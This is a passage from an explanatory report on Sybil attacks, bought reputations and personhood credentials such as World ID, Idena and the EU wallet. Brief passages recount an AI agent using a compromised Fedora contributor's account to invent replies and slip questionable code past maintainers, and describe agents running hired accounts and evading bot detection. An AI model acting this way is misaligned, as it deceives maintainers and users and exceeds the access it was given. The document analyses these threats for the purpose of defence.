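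All these prices are for new accounts, which have no history. Buyers can also get accounts opened years ago and filled with believable posts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) acknowledges that these older accounts defeat detection methods that treat young accounts as suspicious. The paper suggests looking for sudden changes instead, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. An agent could make the change harder to detect by continuing to post about the hobby. People can transfer verified identities in the same way, and some already sell access to personhood credentials.

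Someone can also take over a good record without its owner's consent. In May 2026, a developer of Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, found that an AI agent had been using an existing contributor's account. It had reassigned bug reports, invented unhelpful replies and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Fedora's installer, according to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*. The contributor said someone had compromised his credentials, and the account lost its special privileges. Maintainers had reason to take the account more seriously than a stranger's, although the agent had done nothing to earn that trust.

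People can buy endorsements too. GitHub users star projects to bookmark them or show that they like them, and many programmers check star counts when choosing software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes sellers who offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, groups whose members star one another's projects, and companies that give gifts in return for stars. A rule of one account per person would stop a seller from using a thousand bots, but a thousand real people could still trade stars.

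To estimate how common the practice is, He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short period. After removing projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, they counted 6.0 million suspected fake stars across campaigns for 18,617 projects. When they tested the method on a known campaign to spread malicious software, it found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. The true number could be higher because sellers who space out their stars or use busy, realistic accounts are harder to catch, but some of the flagged accounts may belong to genuine users.

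Bought stars made projects more popular for less than two months and then became a liability. That makes them a poor investment for an honest start-up, but a criminal needs a project to look popular only until enough people have downloaded it. Most of the fake stars went to short-lived projects that spread malicious software. One project with 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, contained hidden code that stole cryptocurrency. People therefore already use false reputations to cause serious harm, but in these cases they bought the reputation rather than earning it. Neither Kai Gritun nor the Zurich accounts are an example of an agent that behaved honestly in order to betray people later. Kai Gritun did useful work and is not known to have abused the trust it gained, and the Zurich accounts deceived people from the start.

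## How do personhood credentials work, and which are in use?

Sellers of fake stars and phone-verified accounts stay in business because most services cannot tell a thousand customers from one customer with a thousand accounts. Personhood credentials would let a service tell the difference without learning who anyone is. An ordinary digital identity can distinguish one person from another but doesn't keep them anonymous. Adler and colleagues give the example of Estonia's national ID card, which citizens can use to sign contracts online but which is not designed to hide who is signing.

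Their limit is one credential per issuer, so one person can still hold several from different issuers. They prefer this to a single issuer for everyone, which could dictate terms to its users, but it makes the limit looser. A forum that accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential could give the same person five accounts. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a network of websites that admit only visitors for whom a real person vouches, and writes the limit as a sum. If issuer *i* gives each person *kᵢ* single-use tokens per period, one person can pass for at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … visitors on a site in that period. If an issuer stops counting the tokens it gives each person, every site that accepts that issuer loses the limit.

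### One person, two sites

Suppose Maya wants a free month from a film service and an account on a discussion forum, each limited to one per person. She first enrolls with an issuer, which checks that she is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. If the issuer relies on passports, it can mark her passport number as used without recording which credential she received.

During enrolment, Maya's phone picks a very large random number, *s*, and keeps it secret. It sends the issuer only *H*(*s*), where *H* is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. This commits Maya to her secret, because she cannot find a different number that gives the same result. The issuer adds *H*(*s*) to a list of credential holders and does not let her add a second entry. World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of the whitepaper for an earlier version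 of the iris-scanning scheme World ID, describes a similar arrangement, in which the user enrols a public key that is the hash of a private key.

When Maya signs up for the film service, her phone must show that she is on the list without showing which entry is hers. Otherwise, the film service and the forum could compare entries. The phone therefore sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sender knows a number whose hash is on the issuer's list and reveals nothing else. To keep the proof fast even when the list is long, the issuer can hash the entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one value remains that depends on every entry. With 16 million entries, this takes 24 rounds, so the phone only has to prove a chain of 24 hashes from Maya's entry to the final value.

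So far, Maya could claim ten free months, because each proof would look like a new customer's. Her phone must therefore also send a nullifier, a code that is fixed for each person and service. The phone computes *H*(*s*, film) from her secret and the name of the service, and the proof covers this calculation too. If the result is 4821 (real codes are far longer), the film service stores that number. If Maya applies again, her phone can only produce 4821 again, which reveals the second claim. Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals* describes World ID as also hashing a secret and a public value for the service and action.

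At the forum, Maya's nullifier is *H*(*s*, forum), say 9067. If the two companies pool their records, they see 4821 and 9067 and can't tell that both belong to one person. The issuer can't tell either, because it knows *H*(*s*) but not *s*. For the same reason, nobody can find the number of distinct people by adding up the users of several sites. Porcelli notes that someone who visits three sites counts three times, and that correcting the total would require linking the visits.

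The cryptography hides only links made through the credential. The two companies can still recognise Maya by her email address, network connection or browser settings. If she collects a credential at 10:01 and a new account appears on the forum at 10:02, the issuer and the forum can also compare timestamps and make a good guess that the account is hers.

### Lost phones and guessable secrets

A random secret is hard to guess, but its holder can easily lose it. If Maya's phone breaks and the issuer has kept no link between her and her entry, the issuer can't tell which entry to cancel. Giving her a new credential would then leave her with two valid ones. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, or short expiry dates so that a lost credential soon stops working. They also think some issuers may reasonably accept an imperfect recovery process so that they can store less information about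 people.

Another solution is to compute the nullifier from something permanent, such as Maya's passport number, so that a new phone produces the same code as the old one. But a nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values, so a computer could try them all and find which one gives 9067.

Newer designs prevent this by splitting a secret key among a committee of servers. In the version from Ethereum IPTF, a group working on privacy for the Ethereum blockchain, Maya's phone combines her identifier with the name of the service and scrambles the result before sending it. Each server applies its fragment of the key to the scrambled value, and the phone combines enough of the replies to obtain the nullifier. No server sees the passport number, and an outsider can test guesses only by sending requests to the committee, which limits how many it answers. Maya's privacy is still at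 risk if enough servers collude to reassemble the key.

*Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) uses a committee of this kind in a registry that relies on an officially signed credential to limit each person to one account. World has moved in the same direction, since the documentation for part of its software describes nullifiers that a group of servers helps to compute (Docs.rs, *Module nullifier*).

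### A formal standard, and room for relationships

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely what a secure personhood credential system must do, using a standard method in cryptography. It describes an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does exactly what the system should do, including resisting Sybil attacks and keeping a person's activities in different settings unlinkable. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can gain no more from it than from the imaginary party. The paper also gives efficient constructions that meet this standard.

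In their framework, a trusted authority issues the personhood credential, which covers uniqueness and basic attributes such as age. The framework adds "verifiable relationship credentials", which people issue to one another as evidence of reputation and real-world dealings. Maya could use both to join a software project, showing that she is a distinct person and that another member knows her work. OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)* describes how to prove that both people in such a relationship belong to the same community without revealing their underlying identifiers.

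This keeps evidence about personhood separate from evidence about conduct, even when one proof combines them. But the guarantee of uniqueness still depends on the authority. If it mistakenly gives one person two credentials, the protocol will treat that person as two people, however good the cryptography is.

### How an issuer knows that someone is new

To check whether somebody has already enrolled, issuers can use official documents, biometrics, simultaneous events or vouching. Attackers must defeat each method in a different way, and each excludes different people.

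An attacker who faces a document check needs either a convincing forgery or a second genuine document. Forgery is fairly easy if the issuer accepts a selfie with an ID card, because AI tools can produce a realistic picture of anyone holding one. It is much harder with a modern passport, whose chip contains data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically. But a dual national may have two genuine passports, and an issuer that counts passports will count that person twice. Document checks also exclude people who have no documents or whose documents a computer cannot check. According to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World claims that more than half of the world's population lacks digitally verifiable ID, although World has an interest in making documents look inadequate. People also depend on the state for documents, and it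 can refuse to issue them or cancel them.

Almost everyone has irises and fingerprints, so biometrics could reach more people. An attacker has to fool the scanner with a fake eye or finger, tamper with the scanner itself, or break the system that compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Adler and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to verify that a special-purpose scanner has no backdoor, while ordinary devices such as phones may not be sensitive enough to detect fakes. People far from a scanner cannot enrol, and others will refuse on principle.

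The comparison can also exclude honest people by mistake, and this becomes more likely as the system gains members. If the chance that two different people's irises match by accident is one in a billion, a newcomer compared with 18 million existing members has about a 1.8% chance of a false match. Even at one in a trillion, someone joining a system with 8 billion members would face a chance of about 0.8%. These error rates are illustrative, but they show why a scanner that can reliably unlock one person's phone may not be accurate enough to find duplicates among millions of people.

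At one of Ford's pseudonym parties, an attacker would have to be in two places at once to be counted twice. Participants can cover their faces because the organisers only need to count them. A single gathering would be impractical for a whole country. Encointer, a project that issues local digital currencies, instead holds many small meetings at the same time and assigns people to them at random, so that friends cannot easily arrange to vouch for someone who isn't there. In-person meetings exclude people who cannot attend at the set time, such as shift workers, carers and people who are ill or live far away. Idena moved the simultaneous test online, but Porcelli recounts that people rented out their keys to puppeteers.

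Vouching appeals to people who do not want to rely on a central institution. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviewed such schemes and observed that conventional identity systems take their legitimacy from bodies such as national ID issuers, which leaves open who verifies those bodies. BrightID, a vouching scheme, maps who has confirmed a connection with whom and looks for suspicious patterns.

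A map of who vouches for whom is better evidence that somebody exists than that they have only one account. Maya's colleagues could vouch for her under one name and her climbing club under another, all in good faith. To get several accounts, an attacker needs separate groups of acquaintances, or a few dishonest members who will vouch for invented people. Honest people who know few existing members, such as recent migrants, may not get in at all. Adler and colleagues suggest adding biometrics to detect duplicates, but concede that this may defeat the purpose of choosing vouching.

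### World ID

World ID has tested the biometric method on a larger scale than any other scheme described here. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, makes the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. World then compares the iris data with that of everyone already enrolled. To avoid keeping complete iris codes in one place, it divides each code into shares held on separate computers, which can jointly compute whether two codes match. A signed copy of the Orb's picture stays on the user's phone.

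People can get a World ID without an iris scan. World offers three levels of verification: a selfie, a government ID and a visit to an Orb, which scans the iris. Each company decides which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. By October 2026 the app was available in more than 150 countries, but the level that World calls "Proof of Human" still required an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A selfie shows at best that a live person was present, so relying on it would be a mistake in a vote where each person should count once.

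About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, by World's own count. Axios cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that put about 1.1 million of them, or roughly 6%, in North America. World's April announcement gives a total of more than 450 million uses, but Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports 150 million at around the same time. Both figures come from the same World executive, Tiago Sada. Neither measures how many people use the credential regularly, because one person can account for hundreds of uses.

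The outside audits examined the software, but they don't establish how many of the 17.9 million sign-ups are different people. Least Authority's *World* (2024) covers the security firm's review of the iris-comparison system, which by then split the data among three computers instead of two. Another of the firm's reports, *Worldcoin MPC Circuit Final Audit Report*, lists a missing check that would have allowed multiple sign-ups.

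World released a redesigned version of World ID in April 2026. Previously, the credential was tied to the device a person used to enrol. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes the replacement as an account that works on several devices and that its owner can recover. The new version also uses single-use nullifiers to make it harder for sites to link a person's activities.

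World has many partners, but their commitments vary. Tinder offers a badge to users in Japan, the United States and some other markets who have visited an Orb, and for a limited time it also promoted their profiles for free. Docusign and the investment firm VanEck were only testing the system in April. Zoom made its version generally available to business customers in October. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that some of the first financial firms to try the system, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's token, WLD. No bank appeared among the customers when World launched a set of tools for banks in October.

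The Zoom product also has a different purpose from a personhood credential. It confirms that the face on the call belongs to the person who enrolled, by comparing the Orb's picture with a new selfie and with the video feed. This is useful against deepfakes, and an employer may not care whether a colleague has a second account. A successful check keeps a "Human" badge on the account for 24 hours by default. Employers can extend this to 30 days, in which case the badge may reflect a check made several weeks earlier.

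Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects data and obtains consent. According to Torpey, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete the biometric data collected there because they had obtained consent by offering WLD. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 on similar grounds. Spain and Portugal acted against the project in March 2024 and Indonesia in May 2025. Not all of these orders were permanent, and Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that authorities had reversed some earlier bans.

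Better cryptography cannot fully answer these objections, because the rulings in Kenya and the Philippines concern whether people agreed freely to enrol, and nullifiers protect people only when they use a credential. If World stops paying people to enrol, it can more easily argue that they consented freely, but fewer people may visit an Orb.

### Europe's identity wallet

The European Union is starting instead from official identities that people already have. By December 2026, every member state must provide at least one free digital identity wallet, an app that holds a person's state-issued identification data. The data must be unique to one person within the member state. According to a European Commission discussion paper that Porcelli cites, proof of holding this data would be enough to indicate a human being, provided that something limits repeated use.

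The wallet already lets a website ask for proof that someone holds valid identification data without asking for their name or any other attribute. But the wallet sends the same signed credential each time, so two websites could compare credentials and recognise the visitor. Engineers have specified zero-knowledge proofs that would prevent this, and a phone can produce one in under a second. The EU's reference version of the wallet app does not switch them on.

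The wallet also lacks a dependable nullifier. It must be able to generate a separate pseudonym for each website, like Maya's 4821 and 9067, but the current design also lets a user hold several pseudonyms at the same website, or delete one and get another. Maya could therefore claim her free month repeatedly. The Commission has discussed pseudonyms with a fixed limit per person as a defence against troll farms, and the wallet's designers consider them necessary in the long run, but the current technical concept does not support them.

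Another obstacle is that, from 24 December 2026, any organisation requesting data from a wallet must register, and few small forums will want to. Porcelli proposes that a single registered issuer should check the wallet and then sign a batch of anonymous tokens without seeing them, using the sealed-envelope technique that Friedman and Resnick described. The person's browser would use up one token at each site, and the site would not have to register because it would never contact the wallet.

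Tokens suit a newspaper that wants to keep out undeclared bots, but they suit a marketplace much less well. A site cannot tell when two visits come from the same person, so it cannot use tokens to keep out someone it has banned. As with the wallet, a person can also get around the limit by deleting their pseudonym at the issuer, and then collect another batch of tokens. The issuer could tie the limit to the identification data instead, but this would rely on the traceability that the design is meant to avoid, and it would fail once wallets start to present each copy of the data only once.

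The EU has made more progress with a related app for proving age. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make it available by the end of the year. Websites can accept its proofs without registering, which Porcelli considers a useful precedent. But proving that a visitor is over 18 doesn't limit how many accounts that visitor can open.

### Smaller schemes

Human Passport, formerly called Gitcoin Passport, gives an account points for each piece of evidence its owner can provide, such as an established social media profile or an identity check. The score is better evidence that the owner is human than that they have registered only once, because a person with two full sets of online accounts might reach the required score twice unless a necessary check allows only one registration per person. *Proof of Personhood Explained*, published by human.tech, the company behind Human Passport,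 also describes Proof of Humanity, a registry on the Ethereum blockchain that combines a video of the applicant with vouching by existing members.

The theoretical case for pseudonym parties is strong, but they have less institutional support. The *Proof-of-Personhood* page in the project catalogue of C4DT, a Swiss university's digital trust centre, lists the centre's support for Ford's version as inactive.

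The First Person Project is trying to build a network of personal and relationship credentials like those in Choudhuri and colleagues' framework. It aims to provide a proof of personhood that works everywhere without a global biometric database, according to W3C CCG's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-08-12* (2025). LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration in which a programmer called Alice seeks contributor access to an open-source project. She presents a personhood credential and a credential from Bob, who knows her and confirms her status as a contributor. Such credentials would have given the maintainers who dealt with Kai Gritun more evidence than a list of accepted code changes. However, a demonstration with two cooperative participants cannot establish how easily a dishonest group could trade such endorsements.

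## Do personhood credentials hold when people can hand them over?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that whoever is using Maya's phone knows her secret number, but not that the user is Maya. She could sell the phone, or share the secret with a stranger for a regular fee. She might never have held the secret, if the person who recruited her kept it from the start. In each case the issuer has correctly checked a real, distinct person, but somebody else controls the account.

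Idena, the online version of a pseudonym party, has left an unusually detailed record of this problem. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, follows its blockchain from the launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its token. Ohlhaver holds none and received no payment for the work. The main findings damage the project, which makes them easier to believe. Nikulin's and Berman's ties to Idena matter more for the paper's favourable claim that the puzzles kept bots out, and for its argument that other proof-of-personhood schemes share Idena's weakness.

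### Puzzles, renewal and a locked stake

Idena set out to give each person one vote and an equal share of newly issued tokens, as a small basic income. To join, a newcomer needed an invitation and had to log in at the same fixed time as all the other members. Everyone then had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story, such as somebody turning flour into pancakes. Members made the puzzles for one another. Because everyone took the test during the same two minutes, one person struggled to take it for several accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the limit at two accounts, or very rarely three, based only on anecdotal evidence.

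Idena's members had to pass its test again every one to three weeks, so anyone who bought an account needed someone to keep taking the test. Idena also locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. Whoever held the account's secret key could withdraw the stake, but doing so ended the account's verified status. A seller could take a buyer's money, then withdraw the stake and leave the buyer with nothing. Older accounts had larger stakes, which made them riskier to buy.

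### What the operators did instead

According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, these rules discouraged people from selling accounts, but operators hired the people instead. In December 2020, an operator in Russia told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the test for pay in local currency. Some pool participants never had their own keys, while others had them but did not know why they mattered. An operator in Egypt shared a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

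In March 2021, Idena began letting members delegate their accounts to a pool, which made the groups visible. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every pool, accounts joined or closed together or in quick succession, and money flowed from them to the operator, which suggests that one party held the keys to each pool's accounts. Transfers between pools linked some of them, leaving 23 separate operators. By May 2022, these operators made up less than 0.6% of the distinct parties on the network but controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

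The evidence for central control is strong. The claim that the people involved were uninformed is less certain, because some could have knowingly paid an operator to hold their keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely. They found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from customers, and the operators of about 14% of the network's accounts said they paid people to take the test. The 40% could also be too low, since the study left out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts. Central control undermines a vote or a distribution of money whether or not the members agreed to it.

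The evidence for the claim about bots is weaker. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots managed to create fake accounts during these years, but they don't describe any systematic search for them. The best support is indirect, because an operator whose software could pass the test would have had little reason to pay 500 people.

They therefore distinguish between "de jure" Sybil resistance, or filtering out bots, and "de facto" Sybil resistance, or filtering out people who act like bots because somebody else makes their decisions. Idena achieved only the first. A technical rule can't easily achieve the second, because a family that chooses to share an operator leaves the same trail on the blockchain as a group of hired strangers. About 12% of Idena's accounts belonged to family-sized pools, and a ban on pooling would have affected them too.

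The operators gained much less power over votes. Under the delegation rules, each pool had one vote no matter how many accounts it contained. In May 2022, members outside pools held about 27% of the accounts but about 89% of the votes. This protection worked because the operators wanted money and accepted the loss of votes in return for lower costs. Someone who wanted votes could have kept the accounts separate, as operators had done before 2021.

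### Accounts that pay for their own hire

An Idena account typically earned $2 to $14 per session, depending on the token's price, so 1,000 accounts earned $2,000 to $14,000. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median pay at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two of the largest operators were based. If a session takes half an hour, hiring 1,000 people at those rates costs $360 in Indonesia or $1,090 in Russia. Even if the accounts earned only $2,000, the Russian operator would have had about $900 left for recruitment and computers. On a higher estimate of Russian pay, $4.21 an hour, labour would have cost about $2,100, slightly more than those earnings.

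Unlike most Sybil attacks, which cost money until they achieve something, this one could make money from the first session, so an operator had reason to keep recruiting. If each hired person costs *w* per session and each account earns *r*, controlling *N* accounts costs *N*(*w* − *r*) per session, plus overheads. When *r* exceeds *w*, a bigger attack is more profitable. Honest members lost out because all accounts shared a fixed number of tokens, and the operators pushed down the token's price by selling theirs quickly.

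Delegation made the problem worse by cutting the cost of running many accounts. Until March 2021, an account had to run its own copy of Idena's software all the time to collect the full reward. Renting a server for one copy cost about $7 to $10 a month, according to *IIP-5*, a proposal to change Idena's rules (midenaio, 2022). At that price, servers for 1,000 accounts would have cost at least $7,000 a month. After March 2021, a pool needed only one server. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while accounts outside pools fell from 62% to 27%.

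The formula also implies that Idena's experience applies less to credentials that earn their holders no income. If a credential only lets someone post on a forum, *r* is zero and the attacker has to pay the whole wage. Using the Russian figure, 1,000 accounts would then cost $1,090 for each check. A political campaign could afford that, but the attack would no longer pay for itself. Schemes that combine proof of personhood with regular payments, as Idena did and as World has said it hopes to do, are at greater risk.

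### When agents run the hired accounts

Idena accounts needed little attention between sessions. An account on a marketplace or forum has to answer messages, do jobs or take part in arguments, which used to limit how many an operator could run convincingly. If each account needs an hour of work a week, 1,000 accounts need 25 full-time employees. Agents can now do much of that work, as Kai Gritun's accepted code and the Zurich researchers' comments suggest, so the operator needs people only for the occasional check. An agent can also get more use out of each hired identity, so operators can afford to offer more for one.

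Agents may also be able to take Idena's test. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) collected 11,674 puzzles from the test. In the most successful set-up, one model described each picture in words and another chose the order that made sense. The best pair got 77.9% right, and combining the predictions of 15 models raised this to 85.2%. Idena's human members averaged 95.3%.

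Idena requires a score of 75% for its "Verified" status and 92%, over at least 24 puzzles, for its higher "Human" status. A solver with 77.9% accuracy would score below 75% by chance in about 27% of 24-puzzle runs. The combined models, with 85.2% accuracy, would pass the lower threshold much more reliably but usually miss the higher one.

Those results come from 2024 models and from puzzles made before August 2022, when Idena began adding noise to the pictures to confuse AI. Models have improved greatly since then, though unevenly with images. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Still, today's best models very likely score above 85% on Idena's puzzles, so it would be unwise to rely on the puzzles to keep bots out.

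If software can pass the test, making everyone take it at the same time no longer limits an attacker to the number of people they can hire. The attacker can run 1,000 copies of the software during the same two minutes, limited by computing power, as in Douceur's analysis. A pseudonym party held in person avoids this problem because each copy would need a physical body.

### How Idena changed its rewards

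Idena responded by basing rewards on members' stakes as well as their personhood. A proposal, midenaio's *IIP-4* (2022), tied part of each member's reward to their stake raised to the power 0.9, so someone with ten times the stake would earn about eight times as much from that part. *IIP-5* extended the rule to the rewards for running the network. Neither change gave richer members more votes. Operators who withdrew their earnings after every session had small stakes, so they would now earn less.

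Before the change, midenaio modelled its effect using data from one period. In the model, the share of rewards for running the network that went to members outside pools rose from about 6% to 22%, while the share that went to operators of pools with more than 50 accounts fell from 47% to 32%. Real operators seem to have reacted to the change, as Ohlhaver and colleagues report that one of the three largest networks closed after it and another closed after later changes. midenaio's *IIP-7* (2022), one of those later changes, also tied the rewards for making extra puzzles to stakes.

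But in the same model, the rule also made rewards less equal. Among members outside pools, the average reward fell from 46 to 44 tokens for those with the smallest stakes and rose from 49 to 3,655 for the three with more than 100,000 tokens staked. The rule still favours anyone with many accounts. Because rewards grow more slowly than stakes, 100,000 tokens spread evenly over 1,000 accounts earn about twice as much as the same tokens in one account. midenaio acknowledged that pools would benefit from this, but argued that a stake in every account would make the network more secure.

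Some newcomers also exploited the rewards by getting an account verified, closing it to cash out and then looking for another invitation. In response, midenaio's *IIP-12* (2023) locked newcomers' rewards for ten periods. Honest newcomers have to wait too, much as newcomers must first earn good treatment in Friedman and Resnick's model. Idena later proposed removing voting power from some accounts. In that proposal, it reported that pools as large as the biggest one, which had reached 1,400 accounts, no longer existed, but warned that an attack was still possible.

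Idena was still seeking funding in March 2025, according to Gitcoin's *IDENA* (2025). In January 2026, Human Passport stopped counting an Idena account as evidence that its owner is human. Passport's *Idena Stamp (Retired)* gives no reason, so the decision doesn't show that Idena's puzzles have failed.

### Sales and rentals elsewhere

People have also sold World IDs. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Another report alleged a price of $30. These details don't show how many accounts changed hands. Ohlhaver and colleagues suspect that sales indicate weak protection, because puppeteering emerged on Idena after its rules made sales unattractive. If they are right, people will probably turn to renting out their accounts when a scheme stops sales.

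The practice also occurs outside cryptocurrency. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, found that one in four gig workers had rented out or sold access to an account. Many of these deals may be unrelated to Sybil attacks. For example, someone who failed a delivery platform's checks could work through a single rented account. But the finding casts doubt on Friedman and Resnick's expectation that most people would be very reluctant to lend out their identities.

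### What each defence costs

A service could periodically ask the holder to prove that they are still the one using the credential. World has proposed having the user's phone compare their face with the one recorded at enrolment, although World conceded in its white paper that nobody can fully trust the phone to run the right software. Even a perfect check would show only that the right person was present at that moment. Idena required its members to reappear every few weeks, and those who had been hired did so. With repeated checks, an operator therefore has to pay the person again for each check instead of buying the credential once.

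The same checks also take up honest users' time, which is often worth more than the time an operator pays for. Half an hour of a person's time costs an operator about $0.36 in Indonesia, while a user who earns $20 an hour gives up $10. Doubling the number of checks doubles both amounts, so the checks can become too burdensome for honest users before they become too expensive for an operator. Face checks also involve processing biometric data repeatedly, and they may reject people whose appearance has changed through age, injury or surgery.

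Expiry dates have a similar effect, because a buyer has to bring the original holder back to the issuer when the credential runs out. Honest holders have to make the same trip, and each visit gives the issuer another timestamp to compare with activity elsewhere.

An issuer can discourage sales further by letting people cancel a credential and get a new one at any time. Buyers would pay less for a credential that the seller could later cancel. World had planned this option but had not yet introduced it in December 2023, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues. But an attacker who can fool the scanner could use the same process to take over someone else's credential.

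A stake that the seller can withdraw works in the same way, but only if the seller has the key. There is some evidence that this can work. One Idena operator complained of theft after a participant apparently got the key to their own account and took the stake and other earnings. But an operator who has held the keys from the start can also withdraw the stake.

Honest people can also lose their stakes. Under the rules in *IIP-4*, newcomers lost their whole stake if they failed or missed a single session, and "Verified" members lost theirs if they failed a single session. "Human" members kept their stakes after one failure but lost them if they missed three sessions in a row. An illness or a broken internet connection could therefore cost someone months of savings.

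Cryptographers have tried to stop people from making binding promises about how they will use a key. A voter selling a vote might place the key in secure hardware that will sign only the buyer's choice. A "proof of complete knowledge" rules out this arrangement by showing that the prover can use the key for anything. But it does not show who the prover is, so an operator with complete knowledge of a hired person's key would pass.

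Warnings are easy to add and don't invade anyone's privacy, but they achieved little on Idena. From December 2020, Idena displayed watermarks during the test, partly to alert people who did not know they were working for a pool. Few of them left. Some may not have been able to read the message, others may not have cared, and operators could replace anyone who did leave.

### Giving the buyer a fake

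Merino and Ford (2025), in *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood*, try to let people hand over a worthless credential without the buyer being able to tell. A person registering to vote or attending a pseudonym party goes alone into a booth, where a machine prints a real credential and one or more fakes on paper. The machine prints the parts of a real credential in a different order from those of a fake, so the person knows which credential is real but can't prove it to anybody afterwards.

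Real and fake credentials both appear to work when someone votes. Before counting, the system shuffles the ballots and the encrypted list of real credentials so that nobody can link them to individuals. It then discards any ballot whose credential is not on the list. Someone under pressure from a spouse or an employer can therefore hand over a fake credential and secretly vote with the real one.

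In a user study, 96% of participants understood what fake credentials were for and 76% made at least one, but only 53% expected to make one in a real election. If 53% of sellers handed over fakes, a buyer who paid $10 per credential would spend about $21 for each vote that counted, without ever learning which votes those were. The share handing over fakes could be much lower among hired people, who may hand over whatever the operator asks for.

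This defence suits a secret ballot, where nobody can see the effect of a single vote. It would not have protected Idena's payments, because an operator would soon notice that a fake account earned no tokens. Forums and marketplaces have the same problem, since anyone who buys an account can see whether it can post or trade. The defence also requires people to enrol in person, and Merino and Ford doubt that online enrolment could offer the same protection without unrealistic assumptions.

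### A cap and a price

Reliable enrolment still limits an attacker to one account for each person they can recruit, and puts a price on each account. Whether that price is high enough to deter an attacker depends on what an account can do. At $30 each, nobody would buy credentials to get free months of a film service that charges $10 a month. But if 5,000 votes could decide who receives a $1 million grant, buying them would cost $150,000 and could easily be worthwhile.

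That price limits how much a ban can deter an operator. If the marketplace in the earlier freelance example required a $30 credential, the cost of replacing a good record would rise from $40 to $70. A fraud that brings in $100 would still be profitable. The marketplace would also still not know how the next account will behave, because the person who passed the check may never use the account. The ban falls on the person who rented out their identity, who may lose access to the marketplace for good while the operator hires somebody else.

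## Does it help to make reputation non-transferable?

A marketplace still needs a track record to predict how an account will behave, but the record is poor evidence if its holder may have bought it. In *Decentralized Society*, Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin (2022) proposed soulbound tokens, which are records that nobody can sell. One account on a blockchain issues the token to another, and the recipient cannot pass it on. A university could issue one to each graduate, and an employer could issue one to each employee.

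Blockchains at the time mostly recorded things that people could sell, so lenders had to rely mainly on collateral. If a borrower's account held non-transferable tokens for their education, jobs and repaid loans, a lender could see what the borrower stood to lose. A borrower who abandoned that account for a new one would start with no tokens.

Weyl and colleagues hoped that a person's ties to many communities would make fake accounts easy to spot and real ones hard to sell. They did not require real names or limit people to one account each. They doubted that proof of personhood could enforce such a limit, because an attacker could always recruit people who had not yet registered.

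### One record, from issue to recovery

Suppose Maya finishes a nursing course and her university sends a token to her account. The token names the issuer and the recipient, and it contains either the details of the degree or only a hash of them. The program that keeps the list of tokens rejects any request to transfer one.

A hospital that looks up Maya's account can see the token, but it still has to check that the issuing account belongs to the university, because anyone can open an account and call it a university. If the blockchain holds only a hash, Maya keeps the details herself and chooses who may read them. She could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she has a nursing degree without revealing anything else about it.

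If the university discovers that Maya cheated, it can cancel her token. If she loses her key, it can cancel the token and issue a new one to another account. This works for issuers that know the holder and can check with them by phone or in person. A concert organiser who issued thousands of attendance tokens could not easily do the same.

Weyl and colleagues proposed community recovery so that people wouldn't have to approach every issuer separately. Suppose Maya's tokens show that she belongs to a hospital, a university, a church and a climbing club. When she asks for a new key, the system picks some of these communities at random. She gets the key if members from a large enough majority of those picked confirm that the request is hers, by talking to her, meeting her or asking for a shared secret. This should also deter buyers, because a seller could later recover the account through the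 same communities.

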